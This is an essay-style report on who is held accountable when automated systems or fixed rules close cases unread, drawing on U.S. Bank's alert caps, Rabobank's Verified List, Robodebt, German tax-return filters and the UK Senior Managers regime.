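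In a contract that divided the risk, the developer might guarantee that the unit would miss no more than 15% of all solvable reports if staff received the 3,000 with the highest scores. The developer would pay if the ranking did worse, while the unit would remain responsible for deciding to read only 3,000. Both sides would have to agree on what counts as solvable and on how far the guarantee would still apply if the mix of crimes changed. The unit would also have to keep sending a random sample of closed reports for full investigation, because it could not otherwise prove that the developer had broken the guarantee.

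## Who was held to account when automated systems failed

When an organisation investigates cases that its software has dropped, it can produce evidence against the managers who let that happen. U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, ran such tests for about five years, got alarming results and stopped. Its parent company later paid several hundred million dollars in penalties, and a former senior executive also faced a penalty. Official findings on U.S. Bank, Rabobank's Californian subsidiary and two Australian benefit schemes record who knew about the problems and who warned of them, so readers can compare the people authorities punished with those they did not.

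### A cap on alerts

From April 2004, U.S. Bank used a commercial product called SearchSpace to look for money laundering. One tool, the Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank later added a set of fixed rules called Queries. Its parent company admitted these facts in a 2018 statement agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice.

U.S. Bank followed the vendor's recommendation and set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. A bank would normally choose a score that reflects its risks and generate an alert for everything above it. U.S. Bank cut the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. The usual reason given was that the Queries were better at finding suspicious activity, but staff did not investigate everything the Queries found, which weakened that justification.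 The bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts, and for several Queries about wire transfers, staff picked which alerts to pursue. In June 2013 the wire report listed more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and staff investigated fewer than 100 of them.

For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. As early as 2005, staff noted that the size of the workforce increasingly determined the caps and listed this as a risk.

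The hypothetical fraud unit does much the same when it sets its threshold at whatever score lets 3,000 reports through. But US law requires a bank to report a transaction if it has reason to suspect a crime, and to base its monitoring on its risks. A bank that instead bases its monitoring on how many staff it has is therefore likely to break the law, while a fraud unit that does so may only have a poor policy.

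### What testing below the cap found

From at least 2007, staff had investigators review a sample of items just below the cut-off for several Queries, which the bank called below-threshold testing. The cut-off was probably about right if hardly any of the items led to a suspicious activity report, the form that banks send to the authorities, and it was too high if many did.

By October 2009 staff had tested 47 items that fell less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 had led to a report. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote in a memo that the rate was 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. Allowing for the small sample, the true rate was probably between a quarter and a half. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told the officer that the rates for four Queries had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year.

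Suspicious activity is most likely just below the cut-off, so these rates are a poor guide to everything else the bank ignored. Under a 2015 order from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank later did a broader review, re-analysing six months of transactions with the caps removed and some of the Queries widened. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, covering transactions worth $719 million. If a report to the authorities counts as a result, the false closure rate was around 9%. The miss share depends on how many reports the bank had already filed in those six months.

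Members of the committee that set the cut-offs wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have the staff to investigate more alerts. In April 2012 it ended the tests. The employee who ran them wrote in the minutes that most of the suspicious customers would eventually rise above the cut-off and be reviewed in the normal way. The colleague who suggested this explanation had admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. The main reason for ending the tests was that they kept finding suspicious activity that the bank wasn't going to deal with. The employee left that out because the OCC could ask for the minutes, and because he wanted to protect himself and his supervisor.

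A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered staff to stop limiting the number of Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced the fixed number of alerts with a score threshold, but they chose a score that would still produce about 500 alerts a month, which an auditor would have missed by checking only whether the bank used a threshold.

### Who knew, and who paid

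The first anti-money-laundering officer had warned the chief compliance officer in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could argue that the test results called for more investigations. He asked for a meeting, got no reply, and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

He was in part an ignored whistle-blower, but when staff proposed reviewing the accounts of customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands, he told them that 340 extra alerts a month were impractical until there were people to work on them. In 2013 he described the bank's programme to another manager as "smoke and mirrors" for the regulator.

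An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned the bank against basing the level of its monitoring on its staffing. In 2013 the bank's new compliance officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that said the caps could cause the bank to miss suspicious activity. The former chief compliance officer, who had been promoted but still oversaw this work, removed the references to the caps. The OCC found evidence of the caps in 2014, after assigning a new examiner who had once worked at the bank.

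In February 2018 prosecutors charged the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, with two felonies and agreed to drop the charges after two years if the company kept to the terms. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the company agreed to pay $528 million, with $453 million as a forfeiture and $75 million going to the OCC. One of the charges and part of the settlement concerned a customer, Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal lending business. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives suspicious activity reports, announced a $185 million penalty but required only $70 million on top of the payments to other agencies. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), puts the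 total at $613 million, including a penalty from the Federal Reserve.

In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former Chief Operational Risk Officer, for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and he had received memos that described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". The OCC had warned the bank several times, and FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for doing the same thing. FinCEN faulted LaFontaine for doing too little about the caps and the staffing, despite these warnings and his seniority. Its case did not depend on his having seen any of the transactions that the bank missed.

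His penalty was less than a thousandth of what the company paid. The chief compliance officer left after the bank offered him a lesser position, and the first anti-money-laundering officer left in 2014. In 2015 the bank dismissed the employee who had run the tests and written the misleading minutes. The number of investigators grew, and by 2018 the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

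### Rabobank's Verified List

At Rabobank's Californian subsidiary, software raised alerts, but staff dismissed many of them under a management rule called the Verified List, which involved no learning model. Staff were not to review customers on the list any further, even if a customer's behaviour had changed completely since the bank "verified" it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay Over $360 Million*, managers pressed staff to add accounts, and the list grew from fewer than ten customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012.

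According to the charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rabobank, National Association*, three analysts had to deal with about 2,300 alerts a month during parts of 2011, or roughly 36 each per working day. The list was one way to meet a daily target that managers set. One of those managers, George Martin, knew the target was incompatible with proper investigation.

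Another policy let staff accept a customer's explanation that they withdrew cash in small amounts to avoid declaring it at the Mexican border. People connected with one business in the border town of Tecate took out $9,500 at a time, sometimes more than once a day, because they had to declare anything above $10,000. The bank had reported this customer for the withdrawals between 2004 and 2009, but then stopped for more than two years, although the withdrawals continued. Altogether, high-risk customers made at least $100 million in suspicious transactions that the bank did not report or that should have led it to close their accounts sooner.

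Rabobank's analysts were better informed than U.S. Bank's investigators, because alerts on verified customers did exist and the analysts had instructions not to pursue them. Still, Rabobank's list of verified customers worked like the triage models that banks now use to close alerts, because it determined in advance which alerts nobody would examine. Anybody could understand the list, so a clearer explanation of how it worked would not have helped. A model later trained on the bank's files could have kept closing these customers' alerts after the bank abolished the list.

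### Punished for hiding a report

The bank's new chief compliance officer, Lynn Sullivan, noticed within weeks of arriving in July 2012 that the bank had stopped reporting continuing suspicious activity. She told senior executives in September and October, and then OCC examiners. In February 2013 the chief executive excluded her from discussions with the regulator and put her on leave. The bank dismissed her that July. Another manager took her concerns to the OCC in April 2013 and lost her position about two weeks later.

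Meanwhile, the OCC was asking the bank for a report in which outside consultants had found serious weaknesses. Executives held it back for nearly a month and gave the examiners misleading answers about it. In February 2018 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the OCC and forfeited $368.7 million. As Paul, Weiss point out, prosecutors did not charge it with breaking the money-laundering rules, although the size of the forfeiture appears to reflect the suspicious transactions it had failed to report properly.

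The cases against individuals followed a similar pattern. Martin, who managed the investigations unit and had promoted the Verified List, lost his job in April 2012. In December 2017 he admitted helping the bank run an inadequate programme. Prosecutors agreed to put off his case for two years in return for his cooperation (*Rabobank's California unit pleads guilty in money laundering case*, Los Angeles Times, 2018).

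The OCC took action against the more senior people over the withheld assessment. Daniel Weiss, the former general counsel, accepted a $50,000 penalty and a ban from banking (OCC, 2019). John Ryan, the former chief executive, also settled with the OCC, Compliance Week reported.

Laura Akahoshi, who had been chief compliance officer while the Verified List was growing, came back in 2013 to help answer the OCC. She fought the case against her, and an administrative judge recommended a ban and a $30,000 penalty. In the OCC's *Final Decision Terminating Enforcement Action*, the Comptroller found that the judge had settled disputed facts without a hearing, and "reluctantly" dropped the case because it had already taken so long. The dismissal came on 5 April 2023, according to the OCC's later *Final Decision on Respondent’s Application for an Award of Attorney’s Fees* (2023). The Comptroller stressed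 that he was not vindicating her conduct. In September 2018 the Department of Justice had told her that it would not prosecute individuals associated with the bank.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to November 2019, removed staff from the point where they would have noticed mistakes. It compared the income people reported while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. Previously, a compliance officer would look into discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the discrepancies themselves. If they didn't, the system could divide the annual figure evenly between fortnights and calculate a debt from that, much as MiDAS did with quarterly wages in Michigan.

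The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. It found that lawyers and policy staff in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet omitted this advice. The Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew that the proposal was misleading and kept quiet. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

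Front-line staff raised objections too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017 about debts she could see were wrong, but her warnings changed nothing. She could give them because staff still saw some of the cases, whereas an investigator in the fraud unit would have had no files on which to base a warning.

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It named two, Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the department. Neither faced a formal sanction, because both had left the public service. Officials still employed there received penalties such as fines and demotions. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission had decided not to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. The anti-corruption commission's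 inspector found that the handling of a conflict of interest had tainted that decision, and in February 2025 the commission agreed to investigate. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Anyone who ran the scheme and then retired was therefore safer from discipline than a less senior colleague who stayed. An organisation that wants to hold its managers accountable for a threshold years later has the same difficulty, because the manager may have left by the time the false closures are discovered.

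### Jobseekers' payments

Another Australian system kept making decisions automatically after the law required a person to make them. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers can lose benefits if they persistently miss interviews or fail to apply for jobs. Officials used to have no choice about imposing the penalty, but legislation passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first. According to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*, the system still automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

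In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* described this as a case where "the law is changed but the system isn't". The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, as Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments* summarises. The system also cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different section of the same Act, which would explain why InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* gives a total of more than 1,000. InnovationAus adds that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had never developed a safeguard that the legislation required for automated decisions.

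Even if the law deemed each cancellation to be the department head's own decision, it also required someone to think about the jobseeker.

The cancellations went on for more than two years, even though people usually notice at once when their payments stop. Jobseekers knew they had lost their money, but they had no obvious way to tell whether an official had considered their circumstances. If they complained of hardship, or said they had a good reason for missing an appointment, that would not necessarily have led anyone to ask how the decision was made.

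DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman's office about possible illegality in November 2024, and the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare charity, raised concerns the next month. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend but cannot punish, and directed these findings at agencies. DEWR accepted every recommendation on the day of publication, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). After a second report in December, it accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department" and said it shared responsibility for some of them with Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Because two agencies ran one process, either could have assumed that the other had updated the system.

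### Sight, settings or warnings

The table compares some of the people involved. The last column covers both official penalties and what employers did.

| | Did they see the missed or wrong cases? | Could they change the rule? | Had anyone warned them? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U.S. Bank's investigators** | Only those in the tests | No | They produced the test results | No reported penalty |
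| **U.S. Bank employee who ran the tests** | He saw the results | He ran the software but did not control staffing | Yes, by his own tests | Dismissed |
| **Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank** | FinCEN did not rely on this | Yes | Yes, by subordinates and regulators | $450,000 penalty |
| **Rabobank's analysts** | They had the alerts, with orders not to pursue them | No | Managers told them no review was needed | No reported penalty |
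| **George Martin, Rabobank** | Some of them | Yes | He knew the targets were impossible | Dismissed, then a deferred prosecution |
| **Lynn Sullivan, Rabobank** | She found the gap in reporting | In part, until executives removed her | She gave the warnings | Dismissed |
| **Heads of department, Robodebt** | The findings did not depend on this | Yes | Yes | Findings of misconduct, but no sanction |

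Whether staff saw a case made little difference to who was held liable. Authorities never accused U.S. Bank's investigators of missing activity that the cap kept from them, and LaFontaine was penalized even though he did not review transactions. The bank was also held liable in the Tucker affair, part of the same settlement, where staff did see the cases. An investigator reported that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies", but the bank still filed no report for about two years.

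Control over the rule and knowledge of the danger are harder to separate, because people tend to send warnings to someone with the power to act on them. The director of MiDAS had the power to stop the automatic fraud findings, did so after staff reported problems, and was not held liable for the findings. U.S. Bank's first anti-money-laundering officer knew the danger well but depended on others for staff, and the official accounts record no penalty against him. These few cases suggest that the people most at risk of being held to account were those who had both power and a warning but did nothing.

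Concealment mattered at least as much. At Rabobank it was the basis of the bank's conviction and of the OCC's cases against three senior people. Regulators may find concealment easier to prove than bad judgement about a threshold, because they can show that an email falsely denied the existence of a report, whereas experts can disagree about how many alerts a bank should investigate. The odd result is that a manager who openly chose a reckless threshold might fare better than one who chose a defensible threshold and then misled an examiner about it.

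Staff who gave warnings also risked their jobs. Sullivan and the other Rabobank manager lost their positions after speaking to the regulator, years before the authorities took action against anyone who had ignored their warnings. If staff had a duty to report false closures, those who did so would need some protection.

### Junior staff who paid

In these cases, the U.S. Bank employee comes closest to being a junior member of staff who suffered for an automated system's failures. The bank did not dismiss him for failing to find launderers among alerts that nobody received, and his position was at least partly his own doing. He rightly passed the alarming test results to his superior, but then wrote a false reason into the minutes. He also prepared the bank's internal validation of SearchSpace himself, and assured the colleague who signed as its reviewer that signing did not mean vouching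 for anything.

Martin, a less clear-cut example, was a middle manager well below the bank's executives, and he had no experience in the field when Rabobank hired him. He appears to be the only individual prosecutors charged over the bank's failures. He does not fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone because he had real control over the Verified List, but people above him controlled how many analysts he had.

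The British Post Office case is a much clearer counterexample, although it did not involve closed cases. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, after the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their accounts. Their contracts made them responsible for losses, and for years courts accepted this as enough to hold them to account, even though they could not see how Horizon arrived at its figures. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the system could have caused such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions. Like investigators in the fraud unit, the sub-postmasters were formally responsible for something they could not check, although they at least saw the figures Horizon produced, which the investigators do not.

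Bank examiners were looking for management failures and had years of memos to work with, whereas the Post Office was looking for missing money and began with the person whose name was on the account. The two bank cases therefore don't show that blame reliably reaches the people at the top.

### Failures that came to light

Prosecutors could quote U.S. Bank's test results because the bank had run the tests. If a bank had capped its alerts at 500 and never checked below the cap, there would have been no figure of 17 out of 47, no memo about it and no omission from the minutes. The regulator might still have objected to the cap, but it would have been much harder to show that a particular executive knew what the bank was missing.

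This affects any comparison of who was liable. Investigators tend to open cases where warnings exist, so the people they punish have usually received one. Managers who never asked are under-represented, although the finding about Morrison is an exception. The same bias gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against random review, since every false closure it uncovers could become evidence. An authority that wanted banks or police forces to test their closures would have to treat failing to test at least as severely as bad results.

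The official accounts also have weaknesses. Companies agree statements of facts with prosecutors as part of a settlement. A bank has little reason to defend executives who have already left, and those executives are usually unnamed and have no say in the wording. In its plea, Rabobank presented the executives' obstruction as established, but when Akahoshi contested her part in it, the Comptroller found that important facts were still in dispute. He also said the reasons for Sullivan's leave were not entirely clear from the evidence before him, although the bank had admitted removing her to avoid being contradicted.

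Somebody was also in a position to expose each of these failures. Examiners had a right to see the banks' records, and the people affected by the Australian schemes knew they had lost money or received a demand for payment.

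## Organisational designs for closing the gap

German law lets software settle an income tax return that no official has read, but only if officials fully examine a random share of returns. A tax office therefore may not drop this check, whereas U.S. Bank stopped its equivalent, testing below its alert caps, when the results became awkward.

### Tax returns that nobody reads

A filter program searches tax returns for signs that the state might lose revenue. If it finds nothing worth checking, the tax office can issue the assessment electronically without any official seeing what the return contains. If it finds something, such as a kind of income the taxpayer has never declared before, it produces prompts for a caseworker, who is generally supposed to deal only with those prompts.

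In Germany, software issued 16.7% of income tax assessments on its own in 2024, up from 12.9% in 2022, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a government answer to a parliamentary question. Officials handled the rest but often checked only the flagged parts, so the share of declared figures that nobody examined is probably much larger than 16.7%. The government publishes only the national rate because it can't release state figures without the agreement of the states, which run the tax offices.

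The main motive for the 2016 reform was staffing. *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), an answer from Berlin's finance department (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen) to a member of the state parliament, describes the reform as a response to a shrinking workforce. Tax offices across Germany had about 6,900 unfilled posts in 2024.

Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code deals with the problem that divided the Australian judges in Pintarich. When software issues an assessment alone, the law treats the authority's decision as made when the processing ends. The tax form must also include a field for anything taxpayers think an official should consider, and filling it in gives the office a reason to have an official handle the return. A fraud unit could hardly apply this rule to its description box, because nearly every victim writes something there.

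Section 88(5) sets four minimum conditions for using such a filter:

- officials fully examine a sufficient number of cases chosen at random
- officials examine whatever the filter flags
- officials can choose other cases for full examination themselves
- the authority regularly evaluates whether the system is meeting its aims.

Random review and evaluation should show the authority what it is missing in returns that nobody reads. Individual officials have some control because they can choose cases, but they need a reason to suspect a return before they can pick it out. None of the four measures gives the public an explanation, and the same section forbids publishing details of the system if that could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax.

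The law professor Heinzten argues that the constitution limits this kind of automation. Because taxation has to be lawful and uniform, he concludes that the state must evaluate its systems and must not cut staff so far that officials can no longer do their share of the work.

### What auditors found in Rhineland-Palatinate

A random review is useful only if staff do it properly. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) reports on an inspection of four tax offices by the state's auditors. They checked 488 assessments that the system had selected at random for full examination and found deficiencies in 293 (60%). Some contained legal mistakes that affected, or could have affected, the tax. In others, staff had not done enough to establish the facts.

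Taxpayers no longer send in most of their receipts, so a full examination should often lead to a request for documents. Staff made enquiries in only one case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they skipped simple checks such as verifying the distance from the taxpayer's home to work.

The auditors saw no difference in scope or depth between these reviews and the ordinary handling of flagged returns. This is not very surprising, since caseworkers spent most of their time dealing only with prompts, and the national rules did not define the deeper examination that random cases were supposed to get.

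The 60% figure measures the reviewers' work, not how often the filter was wrong. It also comes from four offices in one state, and the state tax authority objected that staff had handled most of the cases before it trained them in the new procedure. But auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reached similar conclusions in 2018 and 2019.

The offices had set the tax on these 488 assessments about €175,000 too low in total, or roughly €360 per assessment. Mistakes in the taxpayer's favour came to more than €184,000, and as with false closures, the people who gained had no reason to complain. Mistakes against the taxpayer came to less than €9,000.

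### Why poor reviews spoiled the evaluation

Working groups of federal and state officials decide how to adjust the filter, partly using statistics from each state. The statistics show how often officials departed from what taxpayers declared, and whether a prompt led them to do so. Most analyses in Rhineland-Palatinate used the randomly selected cases, because those were supposed to show what the filter overlooked.

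Suppose 1,000 randomly selected returns contain 100 mistakes that only an enquiry would uncover. If staff enquire into one return in five, without knowing which ones contain the mistakes, they will find about 20. The statistics will then show a 2% error rate instead of 10%, and the working group will see little reason to change the filter. If nobody had reviewed any returns, the group would at least have known that it had no evidence.

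Poor records added to the problem. In almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, staff had not entered the taxpayer's original figures correctly or marked their own changes, so an analyst could not reliably tell what the taxpayer had declared from what an official had corrected. The state authority relied mainly on the average extra tax from the reviews, which does not show why an assessment changed or what the filter should flag in future.

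Reviewing more cases would not have helped. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year and had just lowered the share it selects at random for review from 3% to 2%, the rate in other states. Even 2% is about 26,000 reviews, while 300 thorough reviews that found no mistakes would be enough to conclude that an error rate is below 1%. The authority could have learned more about the filter by having staff examine a tenth as many returns properly. However, random checks are also meant to deter false claims, and fewer checks might deter fewer people.

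### Sign-off or more training

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz wanted detailed instructions for reviewing randomly selected cases. It wanted staff to request the necessary documents, check items even when the sums are small, and record their reasoning so that others can follow it. Staff should not accept a claim merely because it is plausible. The auditors also proposed that section heads approve the finished reviews.

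The state tax authority agreed to look again at the instructions but resisted the sign-off. Federal and state officials were developing a new national system for deciding which assessments need a superior's approval, and a special rule for random cases did not fit it. That system would select assessments partly by sampling, and each state could set the percentages and value limits. The auditors replied that the legislature had made random review a condition of using the filter, so the new system should take account of it.

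A national system that already samples assessments would give supervisors some view of the work, and a head of section who must approve hundreds of reviews may end up signing them without reading them. But sampling by value would tend to miss the small cases that random review is supposed to include. The auditors surveyed other states and found that some already used quality-assurance units, sign-off by heads of section or a second reader.

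Bavaria had a similar argument until 2025. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by the state's supreme audit office, records that the finance ministry considered special quality-assurance teams for random cases and rejected them in November 2022. The ministry said there was no evidence from across the states that such teams improved the work. The auditors pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had them, so nobody could have expected such evidence.

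A committee of the Bavarian parliament asked for concrete measures by November 2024. The ministry answered that it had covered the subject at a conference of senior staff and in training courses. By June 2025 the auditors considered their concerns largely met. The follow-up gives no new figure for the quality of the reviews, so it is not evidence that the training worked. Bavaria also depended on the federal and other state finance ministries for better tools to evaluate the filter, because the ministries jointly decide which software to develop first.

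Airports test their screeners more directly. Their X-ray software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag, and managers record whether the screener notices. A tax office could add test returns with known mistakes to the random cases to measure what share of the mistakes its reviewers find. A fraud unit could do the same with old reports that led to a conviction. The method would be cheap, but staff might resent it, and it would work only if they couldn't tell the test cases from real ones.

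### Sending a whole category to staff

Organisations can also exempt a type of case from automatic processing. In Saxony, tax offices send every private return that declares cryptocurrency dealings to an official, because the form does not contain enough information for software to decide. The official can ask the taxpayer for more information and is accountable for the result, so the responsibility gap does not arise.

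Auditors examined 407 such cases and criticised the arrangement for a different reason, its inefficiency. Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Besteuerung von Krypto-Werten* (2026) recommends a better form that would allow at least partial automation. Saxony's finance ministry is adapting the form and the filter for the 2026 tax year, when trading platforms start reporting their customers' transactions. This order seems reasonable, since officials keep handling the cases until the software has data to check them against. But auditors evidently press tax offices both to examine randomly selected cases more thoroughly and to stop examining others by hand.

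### A named senior manager

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns responsibility to individual managers in advance, instead of working back from a particular case. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must set out in writing what that manager is responsible for. A bank, for example, must make one person responsible for its defences against financial crime.

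If a firm breaks the rules, the regulator can fine the manager responsible for that area if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea in 2016 before it came into force. That requirement would have given managers a strong incentive to get closed alerts tested and to keep the results.

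Regulators have already used the regime to fine a manager who relied on a supplier's software. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly checked its supplier's readiness. By the same logic, a manager whose software closes alerts could not rely on the developer's error rates without checking them.

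How the regime applies to AI became a political question in 2026. In January, the Treasury Committee, a group of members of Parliament, said in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority were doing too little about AI's risks. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need when AI causes harm. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the report's main findings.

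The official replies came out in April. The Treasury said that existing rules already required firms to manage these risks, and the Bank of England rejected the charge that it was waiting to see what happened (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)). The FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how the regime and its consumer protection rules apply to AI. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, conceded that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" (Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*).

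The FCA set up the Mills Review to consider AI in retail finance. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the review left the senior managers' regime unchanged, but the law firm expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), followed on 19 October and gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing programmes. Governance and accountability are one of its three subjects, according to a report from the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Firms had welcomed the absence of special rules for AI but had found it hard to work out how existing rules applied to untested uses.

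David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the guidance did little to clarify what regulators expect (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

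A bank that lets an AI agent close alerts therefore knows that one of its managers will have to answer for the agent. That manager will find it hard to know what counts as reasonable steps. If nobody reads the closed alerts, those closed by an agent look the same as those closed by a scoring model, so a sensible manager would probably have a random sample investigated in full, act on the results, and keep dated records of the investigations and the actions taken. A manager who did none of this could expect little sympathy for not knowing what the agent had missed.

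The regime gives a person with power a duty to explain, but no knowledge of what the software dropped. That person answers to a regulator and has no duty under the regime to somebody whose stolen money passed through an account after the bank's software closed the alert. Firms have to pay for legal advice and record-keeping, and there is a risk that managers will care more about their files than about the alerts. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, most firms reported that it had improved behaviour, but these were self-assessments. Nobody appears to have tested whether it reduces false closures.

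Even without such a regime, American authorities penalised LaFontaine over U.S. Bank's caps. But they had to establish his responsibility from memos and reporting lines, whereas a British regulator could start from a signed statement.

Police forces and benefit agencies have nothing as strong. UK government departments that publish details of an algorithmic tool are supposed to name a senior responsible owner, but no regulator can fine that owner for failing to take reasonable steps. A fraud unit could still name its head as the owner of all 7,000 closures, provided the head also controls the threshold and can order a review.

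### A truthful record of each closure

In early 2024 the police department in Houston, Texas, disclosed that it had suspended about 264,000 reports since 2016 under a code meaning it lacked the staff to investigate. More than 4,000 of them concerned sexual assaults. The practice came to light after DNA linked the suspect in one attack to an assault the year before. Staff had suspended the report of that earlier assault under the code. The police chief said he had told staff in 2021 to stop using the code.

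Staff, not software, had applied the code, and nothing about the practice was admirable. But they had recorded the real reason for suspending the reports, so the department could later count them, find the most serious ones and start going through them again.

Police in England and Wales use a standard outcome for cases with no identified suspect, which records that they investigated the case as far as reasonably possible. If the fraud unit applied that outcome to reports its software had closed without anyone reading them, the record would be false. Worse, nobody could later tell those 7,000 reports a month from the ones an investigator had tried to solve.

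A useful record would state that software closed the report without anyone reading it. It would include the score, the model version, that day's threshold and any boxes left empty. It would also refer to a document, written once for the whole policy, in which the managers explain why they chose the threshold and what they expected to lose. No one would have to write 7,000 individual explanations, and the man who paid the false landlord would get the managers' real reasons, which are the only human reasons for the closure of his report.

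Storage costs little, but an organisation cannot keep victims' and suspects' personal data forever, and it must justify how long it keeps that data. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short here, since a link to another case may take longer to emerge.

Some authorities have moved away from recording such reasons. US bank supervisors used to encourage banks to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. In October 2025 FinCEN and the supervisors stated that the law does not require this. The change saves banks work on thousands of innocent customers, but it will make decisions like those Rabobank's staff made harder to reconstruct. Germany's Fiscal Code likewise lets an authority omit reasons from notices it issues automatically, unless the circumstances of the case call for them.

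Records give no one control, and people learn from them only if somebody uses them. There seems to be no published study of whether better closure records lead organisations to find more of their mistakes. Houston is a single example, and its code was in use for about eight years before the public heard of it.

### Staff who can reopen a case

An investigator who comes across the landlord's account in another case needs to be able to find the man's report and restart it. Police forces' new access to the replacement for Know Fraud should make the report easier to find, but an officer who finds a promising one still needs permission and time to work on it.

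German tax officials formally have both powers. They can choose a return for full examination before the assessment goes out. Afterwards, section 173 of the Fiscal Code allows the office to change a final assessment if new facts emerge, normally within four years. The time limit protects taxpayers from having to worry about an old return indefinitely. A false landlord has a much weaker claim to such protection, so a fraud unit could let its staff reopen reports for as long as it keeps them on file.

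Software can help by searching for links between new and old reports, as Know Fraud did. The fraud unit's system could also alert an investigator whenever an account number in an open case appears anywhere in a closed report, including the free text.

This gives investigators control, and with it some responsibility for what they do about a match. The unit would have to count reopened reports in investigators' caseloads, because otherwise they would have good reason to leave the reports closed. It would also need to log searches, since open access to victims' details makes misuse more likely.

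Reopened cases are a biased sample of false closures because they come from crimes that leave traces linking one report to another. Rental fraud through a shared account will therefore turn up more often than a single theft by a carer. Successful reopenings show that false closures happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how many there are. Kent Police solved a few reopened cases, but nobody appears to have compared units whose staff can reopen closed cases with units whose staff cannot.

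### A victim's right to a review

Article 11 of EU Directive 2012/29 gives some victims the right to request a review of a decision not to prosecute. Under the directive's preamble, a different person or authority should normally carry out the review. The review schemes for prosecutors' and police decisions in England and Wales grew out of a 2011 Court of Appeal judgment.

The police scheme would not help the man with the standard letter. It generally applies only if officers identified and interviewed a suspect and then decided to take no further action. It excludes people whose reports were closed at the first stage, even though those reports have had far less professional attention.

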